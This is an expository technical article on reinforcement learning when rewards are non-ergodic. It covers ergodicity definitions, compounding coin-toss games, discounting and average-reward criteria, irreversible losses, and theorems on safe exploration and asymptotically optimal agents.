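# Reinforcement learning when rewards are non-ergodic and path-dependent: long-run growth, sliding-window estimates and risk-sensitive control

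## Background: expected return, time averages and ergodic rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software controlling a robot, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward, a number it receives after each action. The usual aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the total reward of a run averaged over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. But an agent in use gets only one run. Often this makes no difference, because a long enough run has good and bad luck in about the same proportions as a large number of runs. In some environments, though, the average over many runs is high even though nearly every run ends in ruin. The standard example is a coin-toss game with compounding stakes.

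The two kinds of environment differ in ergodicity, a term from statistical physics. Loosely, a process is ergodic when the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over one run through time. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out what this means for a learning agent's rewards in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, and the main definitions below are theirs. They focus on fields such as medicine, finance and robotics, where people care how a single agent fares over a long period, not how many copies of it would fare on average.

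### Decision processes, returns and average reward

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule that sets the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Fixing the policy reduces the MDP to a Markov chain (a random sequence of states, each depending only on the one before) with a reward at every step.

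Most of what follows uses one small example. A machine is either in good order or worn, and each day its operator runs it or services it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | +10 | Worn with probability 0.2, otherwise good |
| Worn | Run | +4 | Worn |
| Worn | Service | −5 | Good |

The operator decides only when the machine is worn, so the two policies to compare are servicing a worn machine and running it anyway.

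How should the operator score them? Adding up the rewards works if the run has a last day. If it has none, the sum is usually infinite for both policies and the comparison is empty. The common remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how late it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

According to Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and it puts more weight on early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read γ as a survival probability. The agent then behaves as if the interaction might stop after any step with probability 1 − γ, which gives it an expected life of about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

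Changing only γ, the weight on next week, can change which policy has the higher expected return. Suppose the machine is worn today. With γ = 0.9, the policy of servicing has an expected return of about 64.4, against 40 for running the machine regardless. With γ = 0.5, the figures are about 3.6 and 8, so running the machine is better. The two policies break even close to γ = 0.68.

For tasks that never end, Murphy's survey replaces the sum with the average reward, the long-run limit of the expected total divided by the number of steps. An operator who services the machine finds it in good order on five days out of six in the long run, so the average reward is (5 × 10 − 5)/6 = 7.5 a day. An operator who never services it ends up with 4 a day. The average reward uses no discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) recounts the argument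 that it should be the default criterion because, if the horizon is truly infinite, it is doubtful that a reward should count for more when it comes earlier.

Discounted return and average reward are closely related. At γ = 0.9, the servicing policy's discounted values are about 77.1 from a good machine and 64.4 from a worn one. Their average, weighted by how often each state occurs, is 75, which is exactly the average reward of 7.5 divided by 1 − 0.9. The same identity holds for any policy with a settled long-run pattern of states and for any γ below 1. So discounting can change the ranking of policies when they are compared from a particular starting state, but not when each policy's values are averaged over the states it visits.

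### Two ways of averaging

Both criteria contain an expectation, which is an average over runs. To see when it also describes a single run, we need to distinguish it from the average over time within one run.

The ensemble average is the mean reward on a given day t across many identical machines, all under the same policy. As the number of machines grows without limit, this mean becomes the expected reward E[rₜ], which may depend on the day. The time average is the mean reward of a single machine over its first T days, as T grows without limit. It may depend on which machine is followed.

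Baumann and colleagues define a reward process as ergodic in the strong sense if, for every step t and every run,

E[rₜ] = lim (1/T) × (sum of the rewards in the run up to step T), as T → ∞,

almost surely, meaning with probability one. (Freak runs that break the equation may exist, but their total probability is zero.) The right-hand side does not mention t. The left-hand side must therefore be the same number on every day, including the first.

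The machine example shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose the machine starts in good order and the operator services it whenever it is worn. The expected reward is 10 on the first day, 7 on the second, 7.6 on the third and 7.48 on the fourth, and it converges to 7.5. The time average for any single machine is almost surely 7.5. The expected reward differs from this on the first day, so the strong definition fails even though the process is well behaved. The definition holds only if the starting state is drawn at random, good with probability 5/6 and worn with probability 1/6. These probabilities are the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that they stay the same from one day to the next, so the expected reward is 7.5 every day.

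This is why Baumann and colleagues say that the strong definition implies a stationary start. That is right as a working rule but slightly too strong if taken literally, because the equation constrains only the mean reward, and a chain with the same reward in every state satisfies it from any starting state. Since real systems seldom start in their long-run condition, Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker notion. A reward process is asymptotically ergodic if the ensemble average at later and later steps almost surely converges to the time average of each run. The machine that starts in good order meets this definition because its unusual first days do not affect the limit.

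### Ergodic chains and ergodic rewards

The reinforcement learning literature also uses "ergodic" to describe a Markov chain. A chain is ergodic if it is irreducible, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, and aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. This property concerns how the agent moves between states, not what it earns. Baumann and colleagues prove two theorems that connect ergodic chains to ergodic rewards, assuming finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities that do not change over time, and a reward fixed by the action and the transition.

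Their first theorem is that if an ergodic chain starts from its stationary distribution, its rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. In the proof, the stationary start makes the expected reward equal to a constant ρ at every step, and a version of the law of large numbers for Markov chains implies that the average reward along almost every run converges to the same ρ.

Their second theorem doesn't require the special start and weakens the irreducibility condition. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once inside, and within which it keeps returning to every state. If the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, its rewards are asymptotically ergodic. The chain may pass through other states first, as long as it eventually leaves them for good. For example, a machine that is never serviced eventually wears out and stays worn, so "worn" is the only state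 in the recurrent class. On day t, counting from zero, the expected reward is 4 + 6 × 0.8ᵗ, which falls towards 4. Each machine's long-run average reward is also 4, whatever day it wore out.

Without aperiodicity, the expected reward may not converge. Consider a chain that alternates strictly between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, starting in the first. Every run has a time average of ½, but the expected reward alternates between 1 and 0, so it has no limit for the time average to equal. Baumann and colleagues regard the aperiodicity condition as harmless in practice, because one action with some chance of leaving the state unchanged will typically break the cycle.

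Both theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions, and both concern a single chain, which corresponds to one policy. Extending them to a whole decision process requires considering every policy an agent might try. In the classical definition that Baumann and colleagues quote, an MDP is ergodic if every deterministic stationary policy yields a single recurrent class. If that class must contain all the states, even the machine example doesn't meet the definition, because the machine never returns to good order if the operator never services it. Much of the theory therefore uses the looser "unichain" condition, under which each policy may have some temporary states besides its one recurrent class. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) explains that every ergodic MDP is unichain, and that unichain MDPs in turn belong to wider families, the widest of which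 allows a policy to have several recurrent classes. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) notes that "unichain" has several definitions, some of which also require aperiodicity.

In a finite MDP, the average reward of a fixed policy always exists, but with several recurrent classes it can depend on where the agent starts or which class it happens to enter. With one recurrent class it is a single number, and if the chain is also aperiodic, the second theorem makes that number the time average of almost every run. Assuming an aperiodic unichain MDP therefore rules out a gap between the average across runs and the long-run average of a single run. Some authors build this property into the MDP. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences* describes a simple way to guarantee it by giving every state a small probability of returning to the initial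 distribution. This is mathematically convenient but less realistic, because it also gives a wrecked robot a small chance of working again.

When the assumptions fail, using average reward does not solve the problem. It looks almost identical to the time average, but Baumann and colleagues point out that it takes the expectation first and the long-run limit second. The order makes no difference for ergodic rewards, but it matters for non-ergodic ones because the expectation averages lucky and unlucky runs together before the limit is taken.

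### A two-state example that fails

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2025), tried to show that an ergodic chain does not guarantee ergodic rewards, and that ergodic rewards do not require an ergodic chain. One of its two examples is sound, and it supports the second claim. In that example, the chain stays in its initial state forever and gives a reward of +1 at every step, whichever state that is. The chain is not ergodic, because its state always depends on where it started, but the rewards are, because their expected value and time average are both 1.

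The example for the opposite direction does not work. It has two states, with rewards of +1 and −1, and the chain switches state with probability ½ at each step. The expected reward is 0 at every step. The authors observe that the return is an unbiased random walk whose variance grows without bound, and conclude that the expected reward does not almost surely equal the time average.

But the time average is the return divided by the number of steps, and it converges to 0. Whatever the chain's current state, a fair coin flip determines the next one, so the rewards after the first are independent draws of +1 or −1. By the strong law of large numbers, the average of these draws converges to their mean, 0, with probability one. The standard deviation of the total equals the square root of the number of steps, so dividing by the number of steps gives a standard deviation for the average that shrinks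 toward 0. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is 100 for the total and 0.01 for the average. After a million steps, it is 1,000 for the total and 0.001 for the average.

The first of the 2026 theorems gives the same result. The chain is irreducible, and it is aperiodic because it can stay in its current state. Its stationary distribution gives each state probability 1/2. If the first state is chosen by a coin flip, as an expected reward of 0 "at every step" requires, the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. If the chain starts in a known state, they are asymptotically ergodic.

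The 2025 argument shows only that the running total of rewards is not ergodic, whereas the paper's own definition concerns rewards per step. The total is a random walk with an expected value of 0 at every step, but its average over a run of T steps has a variance of roughly T/3, so the average does not converge as T grows. No better example of the same kind exists, because the second theorem shows that in a finite MDP with fixed transition probabilities and rewards that depend only on actions and transitions, an ergodic chain always yields rewards that are at least asymptotically ergodic.

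Rewards can be non-ergodic only if the environment breaks a condition of the theorems, and Baumann and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Rewards may compound, as in the coin-toss game, where each gain or loss is a fraction of what the agent has already accumulated. Including wealth in the state restores the Markov property, but the distribution of wealth then never becomes stationary. The agent may enter an absorbing state, which it can never leave, although a single such state violates only the strong definition. The environment may have disconnected parts, so that the long-run average depends on where the agent starts. The environment may also change over time, either on its own or because other agents in it are learning.

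## How maximising expected return fails when rewards compound

The coin-toss game is about the simplest environment in which rewards compound. An agent starts with 100 in wealth. Each round it stakes a fraction F of its wealth, from 0 to 1, on a fair coin toss. It wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. The reward for the round is the change in wealth, so if we count the starting 100 as the first reward, the return at any point is the agent's current wealth. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory uses the game to argue that economists rely too heavily on expected values. He credits its detailed treatment to a 2016 paper he wrote with Murray Gell-Mann.

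### One stake, two growth rates

Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4F. The mean of these two factors is 1 + 0.05F, and since the tosses are independent, the expected wealth after T rounds is

E[W] = 100 × (1 + 0.05F)ᵀ.

This increases with F for every T. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore stake everything in every round.

Now follow a single run. If k of its T tosses are heads, its wealth is

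W = 100 × (1 + 0.5F)ᵏ × (1 − 0.4F)ᵀ⁻ᵏ,

and the order of heads and tails makes no difference. In a long run about half the tosses are heads, so the logarithm of wealth changes per round by an average of

g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

This is the time-average growth rate. It peaks at F = 0.25, the Kelly fraction (John Kelly published the rule in 1956), falls back to zero at F = 0.5, and is about −0.053 at F = 1. The rate is negative at full stake because one head and one tail turn 100 into 90, whichever comes first.

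| Stake F | Expected growth per round | Long-run growth of one run, per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.25% | +0.6% | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | +2.5% | 0 | 1,181 | 100 |
| 0.75 | +3.75% | −1.9% | 3,970 | 15 |
| 1 | +5% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.52 |

Both growth columns are correct, but they measure different quantities, which have opposite signs above F = 0.5. After 1,000 rounds at full stake, expected wealth is about 10²³ and median wealth is about 10⁻²¹.

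The same problem arises outside finance. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the expected population rises by 2.5% a year. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 0.975, so it eventually dies out.

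How often does an agent at full stake come out ahead? It needs heads on more than about 55.7% of its tosses.

| Rounds | Heads needed to be ahead | Chance of being ahead at F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 56 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 558 | 0.01% |

The chance of being ahead goes to zero, but it doesn't fall every round. It doubles between the second and third rounds, because two heads and a tail leave the agent 35% up, while one head and one tail leave it 10% down. After three rounds, four of the eight possible paths are ahead, not one, as Baumann and colleagues write in their 2025 paper. Only one path is ahead after two rounds, which is how they describe it in 2026. The chance takes roughly 100 rounds to halve, so a short test of an all-in policy will produce many winners.

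### What a standard algorithm learned

A learning algorithm estimates the expected return from the episodes it has sampled instead of calculating it from a formula, which might steer it away from ruin. Baumann and colleagues tested this in 2025 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained a public implementation with its settings unchanged for 100,000 episodes, using the change in wealth as the reward. They then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting each run with a wealth of 100.

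The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. Half the runs ended with practically nothing, so a few lucky ones must account for nearly all of the mean. The policy was far less destructive than staking everything, as Baumann and colleagues (2026) also point out, but the wealth of a typical run still shrank.

The first agent, trained with PPO to maximise expected return, averaged 115 over 100 runs, while a second agent, which the same researchers had trained on the logarithm of wealth, averaged 15,883. The first agent's policy probably did have the higher expected return, but 100 runs were far too few to show it. When the researchers ran that policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010. According to Baumann and colleagues, the 100,000 training episodes include some enormous wins, and the algorithm assigns a high value to the risky stakes that produced them. Someone who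 tests the policy 100 times will almost certainly not see such a win.

Even 48,010 may be well below the policy's true expected value, and the formula above isn't enough to calculate the gap. A constant stake of about 0.69 would produce the same median, but a million runs at that stake would typically average more than 10¹⁰. The learned policy therefore did not stake a constant fraction, and most likely staked less when its wealth was high.

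### How many runs the average needs

For a constant stake, we can work out how many runs it takes before their mean reflects the expected value. When F = 1, dividing a run's final wealth by its expected value gives a factor of 1.5/1.05 = 10/7 for each head and 0.6/1.05 = 4/7 for each tail. A biased coin that lands heads with probability 5/7 is 10/7 times as likely as a fair coin to show heads, and 4/7 times as likely to show tails. So a run's final wealth divided by the expected wealth equals the probability of its tosses under the biased coin divided by their probability under the fair one.

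Statisticians know this kind of average well. In importance sampling, one estimates a quantity under one distribution from samples of another, and weights each sample by exactly such a ratio. The mean wealth of N runs, divided by the expected wealth, is an importance-sampling estimate of the number 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the target distribution lies from the one that supplies the samples. For independent tosses the divergence adds up, and each toss contributes

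(5/7) ln(10/7) + (2/7) ln(4/7) ≈ 0.095.

The number of runs needed at full stake is therefore about exp(0.095T), which is roughly 13,000 for 100 rounds and 10⁴¹ for 1,000 rounds.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse this case, with two binomial distributions, and find a margin in the exponent that grows with the square root of T. Here one standard deviation of that margin is about 0.41√T, which at 100 rounds is a factor of about 60 in either direction. At 1,000 rounds it takes only a few powers of ten off 10⁴¹, which leaves the number impractically large. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates Chatterjee and Diaconis's bounds and offers a condition meant to close the gap between the sufficient and the necessary sample size.

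The usual method, which chooses a sample size from the variance, gives a far larger answer. The relative variance of wealth grows as (58/49)ᵀ, so this method requires about 21 million runs at 100 rounds. As Chatterjee and Diaconis point out, a large variance does not prove that an estimate is usually bad, because the estimate may nearly always be close and occasionally be very wrong. Their lower bound is more informative, because it shows that with far fewer than exp(D) samples, the estimate will probably fall well below the true value. A researcher who averages too few runs of the coin-toss game will therefore nearly always get a number that is much too low, and the sample may show no sign of the error.

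Most of the expected wealth comes from rare runs with unusually many heads. In 100 rounds at full stake, a typical run has 50 heads. About 1% of runs have 62 or more, and these account for about 98% of the expected wealth. More than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 attempts. At 1,000 rounds, the corresponding runs have about 714 heads, more than 13 standard deviations above the mean, and are too rare to appear in any practical simulation.

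Geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of noisy compound growth, gives a continuous-time version of the game. Wealth has an expected growth rate μ and a volatility σ, and its time-average growth rate is μ − σ²/2. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, found that the mean of N runs follows the expected value only up to about time 2 ln(N)/σ². After that, the luckiest run dominates the mean. They used μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, which is very close to the coin toss at full stake. For 256 runs, the formula puts the change at time 55, close to the 58 rounds given by the importance-sampling count.

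Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, proved that the mean of any fixed number of runs eventually grows at the time-average rate, as a single run does. Part of the proof is that a mean can't exceed the largest item in it. The luckiest run's gain from chance grows only with the square root of time, while the drift of −σ²/2 accumulates in proportion to time and eventually outweighs that gain. The growth rate is μ if the number of runs goes to infinity first, and μ − σ²/2 if time does.

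At full stake, a learning agent can estimate the expected return from 100,000 sampled episodes for about 120 rounds, and a million episodes extend this only to about 145. Smaller stakes are much easier to evaluate, and at the Kelly fraction a few hundred episodes are enough for 1,000 rounds. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the policies that maximising expected return favours.

A company with a large fleet of robots does care about the average over the fleet, but that average will still collapse if each robot compounds alone. Sharing wealth between rounds helps. If agents stake everything each round, then pool their wealth and divide it equally, two agents still lose about 0.2% a round in the long run, but three gain about 1.6%. In a similar simulation by Peters, agents repeatedly faced a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. Five agents who bought insurance from one another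 whenever it raised their time-average growth did exponentially better than five who judged each contract by expected wealth and never bought any. An agent on its own can't pool wealth with the other possible runs that an expected value averages over.

### Discounting

In the machine example of the previous section, a lower discount factor could change which policy was best. One might hope that discounting would restrain the gambler too, since the huge expected gains lie far in the future. It doesn't. With a constant stake, the expected reward in round t is 5F × (1 + 0.05F)ᵗ⁻¹, and the expected discounted sum of all rewards after the starting 100 is

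5F / (1 − γ(1 + 0.05F)),

as long as γ(1 + 0.05F) is below 1. A larger F raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so the sum rises with F at every discount factor. With γ = 0.9 it is about 14 at the Kelly fraction, 32 at F = 0.5 and 91 at F = 1. Even an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the next reward, stakes everything, because the next round alone has an expected gain of 5F. Nor would it help to vary the stake, since a bigger stake raises both the expected reward now and the expected wealth available later.

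Discounting does not fix this failure, which comes from how the expectation weights different runs at the same time. The discount factor γ changes only how different times are weighted.

The problem gets worse when γ is close to 1. If an agent stakes everything, its expected discounted return is infinite when γ is at least 1/1.05 (about 0.952), as it is at γ = 0.99. The return the agent actually collects is still finite with probability one, because its wealth decays exponentially.

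The same threshold follows from a rule that Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive in *Why wait?* for decisions about delay in biology, economics and machine learning. Under this rule, an agent should wait for a reward as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. Expected wealth at full stake grows at ln 1.05 per round and the discount rate is −ln γ, so the two are equal at γ = 1/1.05. At any higher γ, the agent should leave its wealth in the game forever. For noisy rewards, they subtract ησ²/2 from the growth rate, where η measures risk aversion. With η = 0 this gives the growth rate of the expected value, and with η = 1 it gives the time-average growth rate of geometric Brownian motion. The discount rate only sets the threshold, so the decision depends on which growth rate is compared with it.

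Tannira and Bettencourt also observe that reinforcement learning mostly treats the discount factor γ as a setting chosen for computational convenience. In *Microfoundations of Discounting*, Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2019) instead derive the discount function from the goal of growth. In their model, a person chooses between a smaller payment after a time H and a larger one that comes a time D later. Both payments are certain, and she picks whichever makes her wealth grow faster. The implied discount depends on how wealth grows and on whether taking the early payment frees her to pursue something else at once.

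| How wealth grows | She must wait until the later date either way | She is free once she has been paid |
|---|---|---|
| By addition | No discounting | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + D/H) |
| By compounding at rate r | Exponential, exp(−rD) | A mixture that also depends on her wealth |

Someone who maximises the growth rate of her wealth can reverse her preference between two payments when both are delayed equally. Suppose her wealth grows additively and she is free to pursue other opportunities once paid. She prefers 100 in 10 days to 150 in 20, because the first earns 10 a day and the second 7.50. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the rates become 2.50 and 3 a day, so she prefers the 150. Her criterion is the same in both cases, although economists often treat such a reversal as a bias.

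This justifies exponential discounting in one case, where wealth compounds at a steady rate and the decision-maker has to wait anyway. It does not solve the problem in the coin-toss game, because the model contains no randomness. In 2025 Baumann and colleagues suggested that work along these lines might make the discount factor unnecessary as a parameter in reinforcement learning. A year later, Baumann and colleagues still called the explicit connection an open research question.

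### Average reward and the order of limits

The average-reward criterion also fails, because it takes the expectation before the long-run limit. In the coin-toss game the expected total after T rounds is 100 × ((1 + 0.05F)ᵀ − 1), and dividing by T doesn't stop the exponential growth. At full stake the result is about 130 a round for T = 100. In the limit it is infinite for every stake above zero, so the criterion can't rank those stakes. If we rank them by how fast the average grows, F = 1 again comes first. Baumann and colleagues conclude that average-reward learning may fail in the same way as conventional reinforcement learning.

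Reversing the order only partly helps. Along a single run with F above 0.5, wealth goes to zero, so the total reward, not counting the starting 100, goes to −100 and the average reward per round goes to zero. With F between 0 and 0.5, wealth grows exponentially and the average reward is infinite. The true time average of the reward therefore separates growth from decline, but it is infinite for both F = 0.1 and F = 0.25, and zero both for losing everything and for never playing. Finding the Kelly fraction requires averaging the changes in the logarithm of wealth, as g(F) does.

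Baier and colleagues found the same problem in a more general setting. They study the expected product of the rewards along a path in Markov chains and decision processes. One of their chains repeatedly returns to a state where it collects a factor of 2 or 1/3 with equal probability. The mean factor is 7/6, so the expected product after n loops is (7/6)ⁿ, which goes to infinity. But along almost every path the two factors occur equally often in the long run, so the product goes to zero and the expected value of its limit is 0.

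The chosen criterion takes the limit before the expectation. For a chain in which every state can reach every other, the expected product is then 0 if the average logarithm of the reward is negative and infinity if it is positive. If the average is zero and the tosses still affect the product, the product oscillates between arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small values. For a constant stake F in the coin-toss game, this criterion rules out every F above 0.5, but it too ranks all stakes that produce growth equally.

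Even deciding between zero and infinity can be computationally hard. Baier and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as deciding which of two integers is larger when both are written as products of large powers. No known algorithm provably solves this comparison problem in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the input's length), although one exists if either of two conjectures in number theory is true.

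### Products and logarithms

With additive rewards, a state contributes its reward times its expected number of visits to the expected total, so a state that the agent soon leaves for good can contribute only a finite amount. When rewards multiply, such a state can make the expected product infinite. Baier and colleagues describe a chain that starts in a state with reward 3. At each step it stays there with probability ½ and otherwise moves to a final state with reward 1, where the product no longer changes. The chain leaves the first state with probability 1, after two visits on average. The probability of exactly i visits is (½)ⁱ and the product is then 3ⁱ. Each extra visit halves the probability but triples the product, so the expected product, which is the sum of (3/2)ⁱ over all i, is infinite. Half of all runs end with a product of 3, and three quarters end with 9 or less.

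On any one path, the product is largest exactly when the sum of the logarithms is largest. But maximising the expected product can give a different policy from maximising the expected sum of logarithms, as another of their examples shows. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action b leads to a state that multiplies the product by 4 once. Action a leads to a state that multiplies it by 2 on each visit, and after each visit the agent stays for another with probability 2/5.

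| Action | Expected product | Expected sum of base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 5/3 |
| b | 4 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the expected product chooses a, and one that maximises the expected logarithm chooses b. Action a multiplies the agent's wealth by only 2 in 60% of cases and beats b in 16%. If the agent faced this choice repeatedly and carried its wealth over each time, a would multiply its wealth by about 3.2 per choice in the long run, and b by 4.

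## Losses that cannot be undone

A good average can hide the risk of ruin even when rewards do not compound, if one possible outcome is permanent. In Russian roulette, a player loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head. Suppose he wins a million each time he survives. If 600 people play one round each, about 500 will survive and win a million, an average of about 833,000 per player. That average does not show the risk of repeated play. Death is an absorbing state, so a single player who keeps going must survive every round, and his chance of surviving 25 rounds is about 1%.

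### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues give a milder version. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns a net 90 points, but it passes through a crowd, where on average someone permanently wrecks the robot on one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns a net 80. The direct route has the higher average reward, at about 89 points per trip against 80, and 8.9 per step against 4. But a robot that always takes it has only a 50% chance of surviving 69 trips. On average it completes 99 deliveries before it is wrecked, for a total of 8,910 points.

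Suppose the points arrive at the end of each trip, and a robot that doesn't arrive earns nothing for that trip. The expected discounted returns of always taking one route are then

V(direct) = 89.1γ¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99γ¹⁰) and V(safe) = 80γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰).

| Discount factor γ | Always direct | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 359 |
| 0.999 | 4,443 | 3,958 |
| 0.9999 | 8,100 | 39,960 |

A working robot faces the same choice before every trip, so mixing the two routes can't beat always taking the better one. The safe route is better only when γ is above about 0.9992. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the agent plans as if it will operate for only about 100 steps. In that time it can make ten direct trips with a total risk of destruction just under 10%, and the extra deliveries easily outweigh that risk.

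Discounting causes the harm here, rather than the use of an expectation. Without discounting, the safe route has the higher expected total in any run longer than about 1,900 steps. Its long-run average reward is 4 a step, against 0 for the direct route, so the average-reward criterion picks the safe route, although it picked ruin in the coin-toss game. The results differ because the robot's rewards are bounded. A surviving robot never earns more than 9 points a step, while the share of robots still working falls by 1% a trip, so a few lucky survivors can't keep the average high. In the coin-toss game, rewards compound and the lucky runs grow faster than their number shrinks, so maximizing the expectation leads to ruin even without discounting.

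A designer who wants to keep γ = 0.99 could instead penalize the agent for wrecking the robot. A penalty of about 4,750 points, the reward for 59 safe deliveries, gives the two routes equal value. The required penalty depends on the discount factor and the size of the risk, so the designer needs to know the risk to set it.

### One policy for two places

An agent can also be stuck where it starts. Baumann and colleagues imagine deploying the robot in either a small town or a big city, which carry different risks of destruction. The robot can't travel between them, so the environment consists of disconnected parts, and the expected reward averages over both.

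They warn that the resulting policy may suit neither place. This can happen when there is a third route. Suppose the direct route is harmless in the town but still carries its 1% risk in the city. The back streets are safe in both places but take 15 steps in the town and 22 in the city. The long-run rewards per step are as follows.

| Route | Small town | Big city | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
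| Direct | 9.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Back streets | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Safe | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If both places are equally likely, the back streets have the highest average, but they are not the best route in either place. A robot that knew where it was would take the direct route in the town and the safe route in the city, averaging 6.5. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the robot should learn a policy for the place it is in. But if it has no other way to tell which place that is, it has to learn how dangerous the crowd is by walking through it.

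### Learning which actions are fatal

The best route could be calculated so far because the risks were known, but a learning agent has to estimate them. To be 95% confident that the crowd destroys fewer than 1% of robots, it would need 299 trips without an accident. If the true risk is 1%, it has a 5% chance of surviving that many. The agent also can't learn from a fatal accident as it does from ordinary mistakes, because it makes no more trips.

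*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because an untried action might lead to either outcome.

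Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible losses by assumption. Some work resets the agent at the start of each episode, and some requires that every state be reachable from every other. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its present position. An agent that has chosen Hell then counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally bad and it can do no better.

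Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this lenient standard is dangerous to meet. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability one to the best value attainable from its current position. An environment is computable if a computer program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision.

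They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability one either make the event happen or reach a time after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to give the event even some fixed small chance of happening. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated.

The theorem needs one assumption, called "No Heaven", about the true environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action may have a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. Without this assumption, an agent could find such a course of action and safely stop exploring.

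The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent walks through the crowd ten times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. Consider a second environment, identical to the real one except that an eleventh walk brings maximal reward forever. Everything the agent observes fits both environments, so it never takes the eleventh walk in the second one either. But the second environment is also computable, so the agent must approach optimal behaviour there, which requires taking that walk. The agent must therefore take the eleventh walk, and by the same reasoning the twelfth and every later one. If each walk has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n walks is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

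Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that approach optimal value only on average over time. The theorem covers events that remain accessible for a positive fraction of the time. The asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have constructed all explore enough to reach the same outcome even without the assumption about paradise.

The word "incapacitated" makes the theorem sound worse than it has to be, since an agent that had permanently secured itself against destruction would also count. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world can hardly lose the ability to destroy itself without losing many other abilities. More importantly, the theorem covers only agents that take every computable environment seriously, however far-fetched. It does not apply to an agent that has some reliable prior knowledge or accepts that it may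 miss a much better outcome.

AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by prior probability, can miss a lasting opportunity for higher reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One action always pays ½. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of ½ to its never paying. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the outset has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, a further attempt has a value of at most about 0.455, so it stops and may lose a reward of 1 per step forever. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues regard giving up as reasonable.

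### Exploring only where return is possible

An older approach lets the agent keep exploring but restricts where it may go. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare the agent to a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift back up. They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

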